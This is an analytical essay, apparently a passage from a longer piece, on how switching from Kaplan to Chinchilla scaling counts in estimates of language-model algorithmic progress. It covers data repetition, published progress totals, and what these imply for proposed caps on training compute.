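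Repeating text works well up to a point. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, including repeats. They fitted a formula for how much the repeated text is worth:

D_eff = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D_eff is the amount of new text that would have the same effect. D_eff is about 3.7U after four passes and 7.8U after 10, and it never exceeds 16.4U. A developer with 10 trillion distinct tokens and Grok 4's compute would need about 3.6 passes to follow the refit's best split. By the formula, those 36 trillion tokens would have the same effect as about 34 trillion new ones, so the repetition would hardly change the loss.

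Developers can also train on text that they would otherwise discard. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, finds that filtering helps at small compute budgets but becomes less useful as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. If that holds for the largest runs, the supply of useful text grows with the budget.

But more text does not guarantee a better model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI publication Transformer, reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in training methods that other companies had made. The companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the split.

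Limited text affects the gain over the Kaplan rule less than these amounts suggest. The 39-fold gain at 10^26 FLOPs compares the Kaplan model with a run that reaches the same loss with much less compute. According to the refit, that run has about 155 billion parameters and needs only 2.7 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.

A shortage of text would matter more to a developer who wants the lowest possible loss from a very large budget. A company with 10^27 FLOPs and 36 trillion tokens that passes over the text only once would have to train a model with 4.6 trillion parameters, whereas the refit's best split is 3.3 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. The model would be 1.4 times the best size, and the company would waste about 4% of its compute. With the printed constants, the model would be about 5 times the best size, and a better split would reach the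 same loss with only half the compute. Overtrained models would run short of text much sooner. A model with 100 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters would need almost 190 trillion tokens.

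## How to count the gain in estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance as training methods improve. Estimates of this reduction for language models reach factors of thousands, and some include the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. The switch's contribution is hard to count because it depends on the compute budget and the method of comparison.

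### Two totals

Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D in the Chinchilla loss formula by efficiency factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. They fitted this formula to data on about 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues quote the figure for 2012 to 2023, the period the data cover. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and say their dataset doesn't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

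In principle, the 22,000 excludes the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. The switch means training a smaller model on more tokens, which the formula accounts for through N and D, not through the date. In practice, the 22,000 may include some of that gain. The fitted exponent for data is only 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in the Chinchilla refit, so the formula underestimates the benefit of extra tokens, and the date factors can absorb the rest.

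Gundlach and colleagues instead build a total from separate changes, starting from LSTMs. The current version of their paper gives a factor of 3,360 for 2023, and the first version gave 21,400 for 2025.

| Change | Gain, current version | Doublings | Share of doublings | Gain, first version | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% | 846 | 68% |
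| Kaplan rule to best split | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% | nearly 10 | 23% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% | about 2.6 | 9% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% | 21,400 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their shares add up to 100% only on a logarithmic scale. Counting doublings is one way to use such a scale, and any other logarithm gives the same share:

log 3.7 / log 3,360 = 0.568 / 3.526 ≈ 0.16

Percentages are misleading here. The total gain would be 73% lower without the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling and 99.7% lower without the switch to transformers.

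The first version's 21,400 and the 22,000 cover different years, so their closeness doesn't show that they agree. For 2023, the first version gave 6,930. The current version's 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5 of the 22,000 unexplained, or 19% on a logarithmic scale.

### What was measured and what was calculated

Gundlach's team trained small LSTMs and transformers and fitted a power law to each. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fits are:

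LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

These two curves are enough to reproduce the total. At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the transformer's loss is 0.757 above the irreducible level. An LSTM would reach the same loss with:

(39.7 / 0.757)^(1/0.067) ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOPs

That is about 3,600 times the transformer's compute. The small difference from 3,360 comes from the rounded constants.

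The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOPs, so the total relies on extending the LSTM curve to several hundred million times more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the extrapolation for this reason and notes that the dependence on scale might change with scale.

A small error in either exponent therefore changes the total a lot. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficient fixed instead. The first range is more realistic because the second method also changes the predicted losses at the scales they tested.

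The factor of 3.7 comes from the loss formula, not from these experiments, and it doesn't affect the total. An early transformer with a good split has a gain of about 1,300 over an LSTM. The team divided this by 3.7 to get the 352 for a Kaplan-style transformer, so a smaller gain from the change of rule would mean a larger gain from the change of architecture. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the change of rule gives a gain of 2.4 and the change of architecture about 540. The change of rule then accounts for 11% of the total, which is still 3,360.

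The 16% share is a rough figure because it also depends on which developer spends 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. In the total, that is the newer model's compute, but the figure of 3.7 assumes that the developer following the Kaplan rule spends it. If the developer using the best split spends it instead, the gain is about 7 with the printed constants (24% of the total) and about 3 with the refit (14%).

Multiplying the 3.7 by gains taken from other papers would also be a mistake. Four later refinements of the transformer would give a combined gain of 3.55 if their separate effects multiplied, but the team measured only 1.33 when it tested all four together.

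### How the gain grows without a new discovery

Suppose a developer who always uses the best split trains two models, one after the other. The table uses the refitted constants and compares each model with three older methods.

| | First model | Second model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 4.5 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 5.7 times |
| Compute needed under the Kaplan rule | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10 times |
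| Gain over the Kaplan rule | 2.23 | 3.95 | 1.77 times |
| Gain over 1.5 tokens per parameter | 1.8 | 1.8 | almost none |
| Gain over a compute-optimal transformer | 1 | 1 | none |

The developer used the same method both times and only used more compute the second time. Measured against the Kaplan rule, however, effective compute grew tenfold, which is a 5.7-fold increase in actual compute multiplied by a 1.77-fold gain that looks like algorithmic progress. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 per year, as it does for notable models, a 5.7-fold increase takes about 15 months. A researcher who used the Kaplan rule as the baseline would then report algorithmic progress of almost 60% per year, while one who used a compute-optimal transformer would report none.

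Each researcher would be right about their own comparison. But the growth from 2.23 to 3.95 isn't evidence that anyone is finding better methods, or that the next model will improve on the current method.

The same problem affects the switch to transformers, on a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. The models' gain grows by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs but stays at the assumed factor of 2 relative to dense transformers.

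A history of what developers gained from 2022 onward should use their earlier practice as the baseline, and count the switch to Chinchilla scaling as a one-time gain of a factor of 1.6 to 2. A forecast should start from the best current method, so the switch adds no further gain.

### What drives the measured progress

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute may explain most measured progress, because the gain from a few changes rises as developers train larger models. For example, the transformer's gain over an LSTM rises from about 90-fold at 10^18 FLOPs to 3,600-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, although neither method changes. But whether growing compute explains most of the progress depends on the starting point. In the first version, holding compute at 10^18 FLOPs still leaves a 155-fold gain out of 21,400-fold, or about half of the total on a logarithmic scale.

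Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes on AI safety, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), calling the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method. He treats the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling as the correction of one mistake, and estimates that other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 probably add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% per year.

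The numbers are consistent with a single correction, since developers who already use the best split have nothing more to gain from changing it at any budget. Byrnes also suggests that the correction came only in 2022 because the mistake mattered little until runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The first reason is plausible, since the gain over the Kaplan rule is only a factor of about 1.1 at 10^20 FLOPs but 5.5 at GPT-3's compute. The second is weaker, because Porian and colleagues later recovered the Chinchilla exponent with an experiment of 1.54 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 0.05% of GPT-3's training compute, although they knew what to look for and had also used compute for tuning.

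It is harder to say to what extent the eight-month figure is an artifact. Ho and colleagues tested versions of their model in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time, and these predicted held-out data about as well as their preferred version. Their data therefore cannot show whether progress came from steady improvement at every scale or from a few changes that help more in larger runs.

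Another objection, from Whitfill (2025) in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is that the 2024 estimate assumes all companies have equally good methods in a given year. In fact their methods differ in quality, and this affects how much data they use. A company with good methods may collect more data because it is strong at both, which makes the estimate of progress too low, or less data because it can lead without it, which makes the estimate too high. In a simulation with true progress of 45% per year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

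Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high, because the fitted exponent of 0.04 for data is about a ninth of the 0.37 found in controlled experiments. Dividing the rate of progress by nine, as a first guess, is probably too large a correction. It would reduce the total gain from 22,000 to its ninth root, which is only 3, while transformers already had a gain of 6 to 8 over LSTMs in direct tests on very small models. Selection bias could still explain part of the difference between 22,000 and 3,360.

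Newer estimates have the same difficulty with scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined scores from 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold per year, with a range from no change to 50-fold. They assume that progress is equally fast at every scale and say they have too little data to test this. The switch to Chinchilla scaling probably explains little of the sixfold rate, since all the example models they list came out in 2023 or later, when developers already knew about it.

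Data quality may matter more than any of these changes. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer text gave a gain of 12 and the newer methods a gain of 3.7, measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests. This 3.7 is unrelated to the 3.7 for the change of rule, because Patel and Han found the best split for every combination, which removes any effect of the rule. That effect would have been almost zero at 10^19 FLOPs anyway.

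Gundlach's total doesn't include better data, so a factor of 12 from better data would more than cover the missing factor of 6.5. But the two studies measure different things, and gains from data may not multiply with the other gains. Patel and Han's combined estimate of 1.57 times per year comes to about 15 over six years, well below the 44 from multiplying 12 by 3.7. They also expect careful filtering to help large models less than the small ones they trained.

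### Limits on training compute

Some proposals to slow the development of advanced AI would cap the size of training runs. A cap becomes less effective over time if better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. One proposed international agreement would set the limit at 10^24 FLOPs. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so it would also restrict research into algorithms.

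Forethought argues that such restrictions would be less necessary if most improvements depend on scale. A cap would keep developers from training at the scales where these improvements help most, so progress under the cap would be slower than past totals suggest. Using the first version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain, which corresponds to efficiency doubling about every 7 months, with the 155-fold gain that remains at 10^18 FLOPs, which corresponds to doubling about every 13 months.

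The next table shows how long it would take, at different rates of algorithmic progress, for developers under a cap of 10^24 FLOPs to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOPs to train today.

| Assumed progress | Time for a 100-fold saving |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 13 months | 7.2 years |
| Factor of 3 per year | 4.2 years |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.9 years |
| Factor of 16 per year | 1.7 years |
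| Factor of 60 per year | 1.1 years |

The last two rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability fell between 2023 and 2025, with post-training included.

Switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling has little effect on this result. Removing the whole "nearly 10×" from the first version's total would lengthen the doubling time from about 7 months to 9, and the wait from about four years to five. The choice between pretraining and all training matters far more. The two rules give nearly the same loss at 10^18 FLOPs, so the switch contributes almost nothing to the 155. It would contribute nothing under a future cap, because developers already know the better rule.

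The switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling is an example of a scale-dependent improvement, but it only partly supports Forethought's argument. If training runs had been capped at 10^20 FLOPs, the Chinchilla rule would have been nearly worthless, but researchers could still have found it with experiments of about that size.

Some evidence also suggests that efficiency can improve quickly without larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling saves only a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 at 10^21 FLOPs, so nearly all of the fall came from other sources. The paper also suggests that past improvements may favor large runs because developers expected compute to keep growing. If compute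 were capped, researchers might look for methods that work well in small runs instead.

Forethought also expects plans that let compute grow while holding back algorithms to work poorly, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. The Kaplan rule is a good example, since the extra loss from following it is close to the variation between random seeds at 10^20 FLOPs but much larger at 10^23. DeepMind published the correction two years after GPT-3. But one mistake in an allocation rule is weak evidence about how easily researchers would find something like the transformer.

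The same uncertainty applies to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own methods while total compute stays fixed. Past progress looks slower at constant compute, which makes an explosion less likely. But Forethought notes that larger compute budgets may also make it possible to find new improvements, so past rates may be a poor guide. Epoch AI considers an explosion less likely on balance but does not rule it out, partly because better data might raise capabilities without larger runs. The switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling does little to settle this question, because a developer who already splits compute optimally between model size and training data cannot gain from it again.
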